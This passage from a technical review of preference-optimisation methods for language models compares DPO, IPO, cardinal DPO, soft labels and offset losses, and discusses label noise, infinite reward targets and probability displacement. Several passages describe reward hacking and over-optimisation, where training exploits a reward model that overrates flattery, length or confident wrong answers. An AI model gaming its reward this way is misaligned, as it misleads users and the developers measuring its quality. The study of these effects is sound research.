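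The DPO loss can also direct most of the training towards trivial pairs, because it weights each pair by the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome. Suppose the winner leads by 2 in implicit reward on a vital pair and trails by 2 on a trivial one. The weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, so the trivial pair counts about seven times as much. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes the same problem outside language modelling, and addresses it by multiplying each pair's loss by a function of the score gap.

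*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how much can be lost when labels omit how much better one response is than another. The paper treats a language model as a set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, with a rule that assigns prompts to strategies. The rule cannot tell some prompts apart, and in the extreme case it has to use one strategy for all of them. The following example illustrates that case with three prompts, adding numbers to one of the paper's own examples.

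| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total quality | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

In this setting, standard RLHF ranks strategies by how many rivals they beat, summed over prompts, so it chooses A. Strategy C is better overall because it loses only narrowly on two prompts and avoids a complete failure on the third.

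The general result covers any algorithm that learns from comparisons alone, even if they are unlimited and error-free. For any starting model with $m$ strategies, there is some goal for which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. This is a worst case, and the factor may be much smaller for real goals. A known voting method also keeps the factor below a fixed constant with only a few scores, their number proportional to $\log^2 m$.

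Zhao and colleagues think this problem affects reasoning in particular. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking (revisiting earlier steps) and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking is a slight disadvantage on easy questions but can prevent a wrong answer on hard ones, so counting wins could discourage it even though it is useful. Because every answer in the experiment was correct, the experiment measured only the disadvantage of backtracking.

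### Why the Bradley–Terry model does not recover the sizes

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the sizes of reward gaps from how often answers win, which works only if judges make mistakes in a particular way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons reveal the sizes of these gaps if the judge sees each pair many times and the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the answers, and so can supply less information than an inconsistent one.

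People can reliably prefer one answer to another even when the difference matters little. Almost everyone would choose an answer over the same answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. If the better answer wins 99 times in 100 in both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of 4.6. This is Whitfill and Slocum's main objection to inferring importance from choices.

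Most preference datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, and a single win is compatible with almost any underlying win rate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, many comparisons of the same pair by one person would recover that person's values. In practice, a reward model has to learn preference strength by generalising from one comparison to others, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) points out. Pooling similar pairs helps estimate how often a kind of answer wins, but the spelling correction and the medical correction would still look alike.

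The inferred sizes of quality gaps also depend on how the judge is assumed to make errors. Zhao and colleagues consider a judge who picks an answer of quality $u_1$ over one of quality $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. This judge prefers quality 2 to quality 1 two times in three, and quality 20 to quality 10 just as often, although the second gap is ten times the first. They prove that learning from such a judge can lead to a model far worse than the best available.

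Mixing judgments from different people creates a similar problem. In an example based on *The Sign Estimator* (2025), 70% of people slightly prefer the first of two options, with a utility gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the second, with a gap of 10. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first option wins 51% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices therefore favours the first option, although the second has an average utility 2.3 higher. Making the minority's preference stronger hardly changes the choices. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't depend on such disagreement, because it concerns a single developer's preferences.

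### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Economists use this measure, willingness to pay, to value goods that have no market price. Five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar, at least if small sums don't change how much a person values money. A five-point rating scale is unsuitable because an answer rated five need not be five times as good as an answer rated one.

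The labellers ranked two answers and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse, though no one actually paid. For some labels, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1. To put the labellers' values on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's values by their standard deviation.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One high value, 6.34, was for replacing a reply containing only "#NAME?" with an explanation of common data structures. A low value, 0.13, was for a more formal and informative description of the nuclear family.

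Only one labeller judged each comparison used in training. On a small separate set, the researchers report that labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If this means they agreed on which answer was better, chance agreement would be 50%, so even the direction of many labels is uncertain.

To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - w\big)^2.$$

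Here $w$ is the amount the labeller would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) stops widening the gap in implicit reward between the two answers once it matches $w$. On held-out pairs, CDPO's learned gaps predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. This suggests that the amounts are more than noise, although the test favours CDPO because it was trained to match such amounts.

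The researchers also found that the distribution of the amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This is weaker evidence against the model than they suggest, because the assumption concerns errors in judging a single pair, while their data combine such errors with real differences between thousands of pairs.

### What happened when models trained on the amounts

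The cleanest experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so people could judge which model they preferred overall. For each prompt, labellers gave a win/loss label and said how much better the winning answer was. Training then adjusted a single number, the share of answers taken from the first model. CDPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4.

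The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 92% of these and DPO in 33%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller was indifferent. So CDPO alone was right in 32 cases, DPO alone was right in 4, and the labeller was indifferent in 12. This is good evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, even though people's answers are noisy. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

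They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated judgments. A reward model scored both answers in each pair from a large public dataset. The training data for DPO showed only which answer won, while the data for CDPO included the exact score gap. CDPO's gain in average score over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. On held-out pairs, the two methods ranked answers about equally well when the score gap was small, but CDPO did better when the gap was medium or large.

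The last experiment repeated the training with the human data. The first five rows below show how often each model's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer first on held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
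| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Stylistic differences | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The direction of these results supports the argument that win/loss training favours style, but only weakly, because the effects are small. Overall, both models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, and they scored below it on substantive differences. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars and don't report the number of pairs for the last two categories. The stylistic results are consistent with six and five correct answers out of nine, a difference of one pair.

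The results also varied with $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the table. With $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy over all pairs was 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO. With $\beta = 0.25$, it was 34% for both, well below chance. CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, but this sensitivity to $\beta$ makes any single comparison hard to trust. Rafailov and colleagues had also found that the accuracy of the implicit reward is a poor guide to the quality of a model's output.

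Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, tests the written answers themselves. CDPO's win rate there was 2.1 points higher, a relative gain of about 55% because the base was very low. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most 0.4 points.

Neither training experiment isolates the effect of the label, because CDPO also changes the loss. A useful control would keep the squared error but give every pair the same target, as IPO does. If that did as well as CDPO, the benefit would come from having a target at all, and varying it between pairs would add nothing.

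### From missing sizes to over-optimisation

Win/loss labels don't record how much better one answer is than another, and this omission could cause over-optimisation even if the judge never made a mistake. Suppose training starts with model A, which avoids the medical error, and moves to model B, which has better style on two prompts. The number of prompts won rises from one to two, so training that counts wins would reward the change, even though true quality falls by 99.6 points.

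The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is common or becomes more likely as training continues. Whitfill and Slocum did not plot true quality against KL divergence in any experiment. The simulation compares the methods by training step, but at the same step their models may have moved different distances from the reference model, so it cannot show whether CDPO delays the peak, reduces the decline after it or simply learns faster.

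Most known cases of gaming instead occur because a judge or reward model overrates a feature such as length, confidence or flattery. Recording the size of a preference doesn't correct this error, and can make it worse. Suppose a labeller would pay $5 to get a confident wrong answer instead of a hesitant correct one, and $0.20 to have a spelling error corrected. Win/loss labels count these two preferences equally, but using the dollar amounts gives the mistaken preference a target 25 times as large.

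The simulation could not reveal this problem because CDPO trained on exact score gaps from a reward model that defined true quality, so its labels contained no errors to exploit. The result shows how much it can help to know the size of each quality gap exactly. Human estimates of those gaps, from labellers who agreed 67% of the time, are far from exact.

### When the correct order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order, even if its scores misstate how much better one answer is than another. If three answers have true qualities of 1, 2 and 3, a reward model that scores them 1, 2 and 300 still identifies the best one. They make this claim for methods that sample several answers and choose among them, and for some simple kinds of reinforcement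 learning.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the argument is sound. The method chooses an answer separately for each prompt, so choosing a better answer to a spelling question never worsens the answer to a medical one. Step 2 of Whitfill and Slocum's argument therefore doesn't apply, and the sizes of the improvements make no difference.

Sun and colleagues tested a reward model that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model both to label the comparisons and to measure true quality. They then used each reward model they had trained to pick the best of 500 answers. Across more than 12,000 runs, these classifiers usually did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential for this use. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained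 on scores, so it doesn't show whether scores would have helped to learn the order of the answers.

They also found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons can also show which of two gaps in quality is larger. If a judge ranks the good medical answer first, then the good spelling answer, the bad spelling answer and the bad medical answer, the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the spelling answers. If the two ranges only partly overlap, we can't tell from the order which gap is larger.

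When a model is trained under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so ordering the answers correctly is not enough. In the medical and spelling calculation above, both rewards ordered the answers correctly, but one gave a larger gain for the same KL divergence.

The size of the gaps between rewards also affects the speed of reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that orders answers perfectly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the answers the language model is likely to write. To test this, they compressed a ground-truth reward, which kept the order of the answers but narrowed the gaps between them. The compressed reward improved true quality more slowly than reward models trained on win/loss labels, even though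 those models ordered only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly.

In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the win/loss reward models did better than the uncompressed ground-truth reward, which had the exact sizes of quality differences as well as the correct order. The win/loss models separated the scores of likely answers more widely and so gave a stronger training signal. This advantage was temporary, and with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall because of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues also found that training with more accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality with less KL divergence.

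## Can win/loss labels push a model without limit?

In theory, win/loss labels can push a model without limit. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the losing answer's probability goes to zero, however large the coefficient $\beta$ on the KL penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed a loss that learns from the same labels but has a finite target.

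### Why the best-fitting gap is infinite

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer A beats answer B with probability $p$, the reward gap that fits best is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 99% gives a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% gives 6.9. A win rate of 100% gives no finite gap, because the logistic function approaches 1 without reaching it.

In DPO the implicit reward takes the place of the reward, so the model fits the data best when

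$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A log-ratio gap of $\Delta$ means that training has multiplied the odds of A against B by $e^{\Delta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 99% win rate requires a gap of 46, which multiplies the odds by about $10^{20}$. A 100% win rate requires an infinite gap, so B's probability has to go to zero. Doubling $\beta$ halves the first gap to 23 but leaves the second infinite. The KL penalty therefore constrains the model less as the preferences become more one-sided.

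Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so every pair looks unanimous, even though people seldom all agree. Even with three judgments per pair, if 80% of judges would prefer A, there is a 52% chance that all three agree. Azar and colleagues add that an answer which appears once and loses has no wins, so DPO pushes its probability to zero. They expect this to be common when there are far more possible answers than comparisons.

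A test of the argument used a toy model with three possible answers and no prompt. The data held one comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. For every value of $\beta$ tested, DPO ended up giving answer A with probability 1.

In theory, RLHF has the same optimum, since fitting a reward model to these labels also requires infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because the learned rewards stay finite. If fitting stops at a reward gap of 3, the optimum for reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ is a log-ratio gap of 30, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

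### Finite targets from the same labels

Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the chance that the model's answer beats a random answer from the source that supplied the data, minus the usual KL penalty. If $P(y)$ is that chance for answer $y$, the optimum gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y)/\beta)$. The win chance replaces the reward and can't exceed 1, so the exponent can't exceed $1/\beta$.

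Suppose the source produces A and B equally often and A always beats B. A random opponent is A half the time, which counts as an even contest, and B half the time. So $P(A) = 0.75$ and $P(B) = 0.25$. Dividing the difference by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is the target in the IPO loss:

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Starting from even odds, A's share rises to 99.3%. With $\beta = 1$ it rises only to 62%, so with this method a stronger penalty does keep the model closer to the reference model. The toy experiment showed the same difference between the two methods.

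Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, keeps the logistic loss but treats each label as wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$. The loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The second term grows as the gap widens. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) presents the gradient of this loss alongside those of DPO and IPO. The gradient implies that the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is about 22 for a pair whose labels all favour the same response.

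The table shows the log-ratio gap that each loss favours when judges compare the same two answers many times, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| A's win rate in the data | DPO | DPO with 10% smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 21.9 | 5.0 |
| 100% | infinite | 22.0 | 5.0 |

IPO and label smoothing both set a finite target using only win/loss labels, so bounding the target is a separate remedy from making the labels continuous. IPO's target is to multiply the odds of the winning answer by 148, whether that answer corrects a dangerous dose or a spelling mistake. Its loss is the squared-error loss of Whitfill and Slocum's CDPO with every improvement valued at 0.5.

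Continuous labels don't guarantee a tight limit on how far training pushes the model. If a team multiplies each pair's logistic loss by the score gap, the loss still has no minimum. A loss that fits the model's log-ratio gap to a measured score gap does have a minimum, but it may be at a large log-ratio gap. One of Whitfill and Slocum's labellers valued an improvement at 6.34. With $\beta = 0.1$, the matching log-ratio gap is 63, which is larger than the gap that minimises DPO's loss for a 99% win rate.

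In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, IPO showed the same rise and fall as DPO, except that the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. IPO's target is finite, so these results suggest that infinite targets are not the main cause of over-optimisation. A finite target may help, but it does not prevent over-optimisation on its own.

### What keeps real training finite

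No real training run reaches an infinite gap. As the gap widens, the updates shrink, and at some point the developers stop. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ falls below a tolerance $\tau$. For DPO the gap at that point is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.001, a pair with a one-sided record stops at a gap of 46, the same gap that a true win rate of 99% would produce. Lowering the tolerance tenfold increases the gap only to 69. The gap therefore grows slowly, and the practical danger is that ordinary training makes it very large.

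However, stopping early does not show how far the model has moved. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs with four values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.01. The KL divergence was highest at 0.002, at 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01. With very small values the model hardly moved, although one would expect a smaller $\beta$ to let it move further, because $\beta$ also multiplies the size of each update and so a small $\beta$ slows training down. The experiment used plain gradient descent, and the optimisers that most developers use partly hide the effect.

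Validation loss is no better a guide for choosing between runs. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on another dataset had nearly identical validation losses, but one had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their win rates on a benchmark of general requests differed by about 14 percentage points.

Most mathematical analyses of these methods describe training at convergence, so they may reveal little about a run that stops early. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li instead analyse DPO, IPO and related losses after a limited number of steps, and describe how generalisation worsens as more labels are wrong.

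Shared parameters also limit the reward gaps, because widening the gap on one pair may narrow it on another. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that, when the model can't fit every preference, DPO reaches a compromise that gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons. For example, if a friendly opening wins in nine of ten similar pairs and the model can't distinguish the pairs, the best reward gap is only about 2.2.

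This protection depends on conflict between the labels. If the model can rank the winner above the loser in every training pair, widening all the gaps still lowers the loss, and there is again no finite optimum. A large model trained on a fixed dataset with one judgment per pair may come close to this, especially over several passes through the data. Training then relies mainly on early stopping to limit the gaps.

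### Both answers can become less likely

A finite gap between two answers does not determine how likely the model is to give either of them. In DPO, both can become less likely while the gap stays the same. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out that this is also true of IPO, and conclude that its KL penalty also fails.

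Say the reference model gives A and B 10% of the time each, and other answers 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is zero when A is 148 times as likely as B. Training can achieve this by raising A to 19.9% and lowering B to 0.1%, without changing the probabilities of other answers. The loss is also zero if A falls to 1.48%, B falls to 0.01%, and the remaining 98.5% goes to a single absurd answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand times. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.13 in the first case and 6.8 in the second.

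Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the reference model might give. In an appendix, they show that leaving one out produces infinitely many optima. Comparisons for a language model always leave out almost all possible answers, so the assumption never holds.

The probability of preferred answers does fall in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and both answers were single words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%. They report similar results with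 IPO, so its finite target did not prevent the fall.

The paper attributes this to how a language model represents words internally, as long lists of numbers in which similar words have similar entries. Training on the pair moves the model along the difference between the winner's list and the loser's. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what they have in common, and what is left can point towards "Yes". The more similar the two answers are to the model, the more probability the winner tends to lose.

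The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the loss improved. The labels were right, so a judge's bias did not cause the drop. Removing pairs whose answers were too similar prevented it, and worked better than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.

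The fall extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers in held-out test data. This can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers with different wording, but it does damage if the probability moves to worse answers, and the loss is the same in both cases.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to a part of the DPO loss that is only partly computed. They rewrite the loss as two terms. The first makes answers that win more than half their comparisons more likely and the others less likely. The second does not depend on the labels and pulls the model back towards the reference model. This pull would settle the probability of every possible answer if DPO computed it over all of them, but DPO computes it only on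 the labelled pairs.

PRO restores the missing part with little computation by treating all unlabelled answers as one large answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers. At the optimum, preferred answers gain probability relative to this unlabelled group and rejected answers lose it. An optimum exists only if developers choose the strength of the pull properly. PRO accepts wins and losses, thumbs up or down, and numerical scores, so the repair doesn't depend on the format of the label.

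Another reply is to keep collecting comparisons during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of IPO in which the current model writes both answers in each pair. If the model starts giving an absurd answer, that answer soon appears in a comparison and can lose. But people can't judge every new pair, so a trained preference model does it. Training can exploit that model's errors, as it would a reward model's.

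### Small errors about near-certain preferences

Large finite reward gaps are also a problem, because small errors in near-certain preferences can greatly change the model's other preferences. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three answers. In the data, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Nobody has compared A with B, so the Bradley–Terry model computes that preference by adding the reward gap between A and C to the gap between C and B.

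Suppose two training runs miss the first figure by 1% in opposite directions, and learn that A beats C 99.99% or 98.01% of the time. The reward gap is 9.2 in one run and 3.9 in the other. Both runs put C behind B by 3.9. The first therefore predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the first run, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for this effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by using DPO to teach it preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and the second beat the third at a rate varied from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in that rate moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these swings happened where the theory doesn't predict them, which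 Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attributed to the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation. The experiment shows that the model is unstable but only partly supports their explanation of why.

Xu and Kankanhalli describe a choice between representing strong preferences faithfully and weakening them for stability. Label smoothing weakens them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would shrink the difference between the two runs' reward gaps from 5.3 to 0.16, but the model would treat a preference that holds 99.99% of the time as if it held about 90% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that models of rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than models of pairs, though such rankings cost more to collect.

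Near-certain judgments can also contradict the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry A must beat C 99.99% of the time. A judge who picks the better answer 99% of the time in every pair breaks this rule, even though the judge ranks the answers consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures such contradictions by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of answers (A over B, B over C, C over A). The sum should be zero, but it is 4.6 for this judge and would be 0.4 for a judge who is 60% reliable on every pair.

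Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove the error that these contradictions cause in DPO. Their bounds assume that no preference is completely certain, because a certain preference would make the log-odds infinite. The theory therefore leaves out the certain preferences that Azar and colleagues worried about. Preferences also look certain in a dataset with only one judgment per pair.

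### Sampling and repeated rounds

IPO avoids infinite log-odds by averaging win rates, but an answer's average depends on its opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed way of sampling answers makes IPO always favour an answer that beats each of the others more than half the time. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B always beats C. If each answer's opponent is picked at random from all three, including itself, A wins 53% of the time and B wins 65%, so IPO raises B more than A. Sampling strong answers more often can correct this, but the right proportions depend on preferences the developers don't yet know.

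IPO's bound also applies to only one round of training. Developers often train in several rounds, in which the latest model writes the answers for the next comparisons and may also become the new reference model. If A always beats B and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of A over B by 148 each round, or by nearly 500 million over four rounds.

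Chen and colleagues prove that such a loop can collapse onto a few answers when the preferences have a clear order. When the preferences run in a circle, so that A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, the model can keep swinging between answers. They find similar behaviour in DPO. Whether a loop is stable depends on how strongly each round updates the model, how many of the sampled answers come from the latest model, and how far the reference model moves between rounds. They identify settings of these three factors that guarantee convergence with ordinary win/loss labels.

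## Does training on score gaps instead of wins reduce over-optimisation?

Direct preference training can use the gap between two answers' quality scores in several ways. Some give the model a finite target that depends on the size of the gap, while others only change how strongly each pair affects training. In several experiments, models trained on score gaps gave better answers than models trained on wins. There is much less evidence that score gaps delay or soften the fall in quality later in training.

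### Matching the implicit reward to the score

The most direct method replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. If $s$ is an answer's score, training minimises

$$\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the gap in implicit reward equals the score gap. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the target for the log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is the score gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 0.3 gives a target of 3, which multiplies the odds of the better answer by 20. A score gap of 0.05 gives a target of 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. IPO would multiply the odds by 148 in both cases, and DPO has no finite target for either.

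Several groups have used this loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take the scores from a reward model and call the method distillation, because the language model learns to reproduce the reward model's preferences. They note that Zhaolin Gao and colleagues' REBEL algorithm uses the same loss on answers that the model writes during training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related method, first proposed at NVIDIA, that adds a factor $\eta$ to scale the reward. Whitfill and Slocum's loss has the same form but uses amounts of money instead of a reward model's scores.

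A scale factor is useful because the units of a score are arbitrary. If a judge marks answers from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.3 becomes a gap of 30, and the log-ratio target rises from 3 to 300. Developers can correct for this with $\eta$ or $\beta$, but they have to choose the value.

Score gaps do have one clear advantage over IPO's fixed target, in that they are consistent with one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a log-ratio gap of 5 for every pair, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three targets can't all be met. Fisch and colleagues calculate that IPO separates A from C by 10 if the data hold only the first two comparisons. Adding the third shrinks that separation to 6.7, even though it confirms that A is better than C. Differences between scores always add up, so a loss that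 matches them avoids this conflict. Gaps that people state separately for each pair, such as willingness to pay, may still contradict one another.

Fisch and colleagues also prove that, if the training pairs cover every possible answer, the model that minimises this loss maximises the standard RLHF objective for the same scores. So if flattering answers are scored too highly, the trained model will flatter as much as the RLHF optimum, even though its training targets are finite.

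In practice the pairs cover very few answers, so both answers in a pair can become less likely, as happens with DPO and IPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a penalty that keeps the two answers' combined probability, adjusted for length, close to its starting value. The method still uses ordinary win/loss labels.

### Soft labels

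A soft label gives the probability $p$ that the first answer wins, instead of treating a win as certain. The simplest loss for soft labels averages the DPO losses for the two possible outcomes, with weights $p$ and $1-p$. This is label smoothing with a separate smoothing value for each pair. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. If developers set $p$ to the logistic function of the score gap, the target is the same as in the squared-error method. A score gap of 0.3 then becomes a soft label of 57%, and a gap of 0.05 becomes 51%.

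Both losses pull towards that target, but soft labels limit the damage from a single extreme score. Suppose a scoring error produces a gap of 6. At the start of training, squared error pulls 20 times as hard on that pair as on a pair with a gap of 0.3. Soft labels pull only about 7 times as hard, because their pull depends on the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

Soft labels can also come from votes. If seven people in ten prefer an answer, then $p = 0.7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target multiplies that answer's odds by about 4,800. The label then measures how many people prefer the answer, which can differ from how much better it is.

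*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that matching soft labels can hold a model too close to its data. Its simulation has 100 possible answers, whose true reward rises steadily from the first to the last, and 500,000 training examples clustered around the 20th and the 70th. Training with the weighted-average loss, which matches the soft labels, left the most likely answer in the low-reward cluster, while DPO moved probability to the high-reward region. A language model that always writes its most likely answer would therefore have done worse with the loss that is more faithful to the labels. But that loss was fitting its target correctly, and a smaller $\beta$ would also have moved probability towards the better answers. The simulation shows that a finite target can be too conservative, which is a problem of how strongly to optimise.

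### Using the score gap without a finite target

The same paper proposes a different loss for soft labels:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\beta\Delta\big).$$

A pair with $p = 0.5$ has no effect, and a pair with $p = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while this loss gives a pair a weight of 0.45 if $p = 0.95$ and 0.05 if $p = 0.55$. The researchers simulated soft labels with a language model as the judge. They report that soft labels produced better answers than binary labels, especially when most of the soft labels showed only moderate confidence, and that soft labels mitigated over-optimisation. With this loss, any reduction in over-optimisation must come from smaller updates on close pairs, because the loss has no minimum for any $p$ above 0.5.

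Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead require the winner to lead by a set amount:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset $\delta$. With $\alpha = 0$ the loss is ordinary DPO. Suppose the winner already leads by 2 in implicit reward. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12, while an offset of 2 raises the weight to 0.5, so training widens the gap more strongly. The offset directs more of the training to pairs with a large difference in quality. The gap can still grow after the winner has the required lead, because widening it further keeps reducing the loss towards zero.

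Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses the gap in the opposite way. Rho trains a reward model on the win/loss labels and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the reward gap $h$:

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)}.$$

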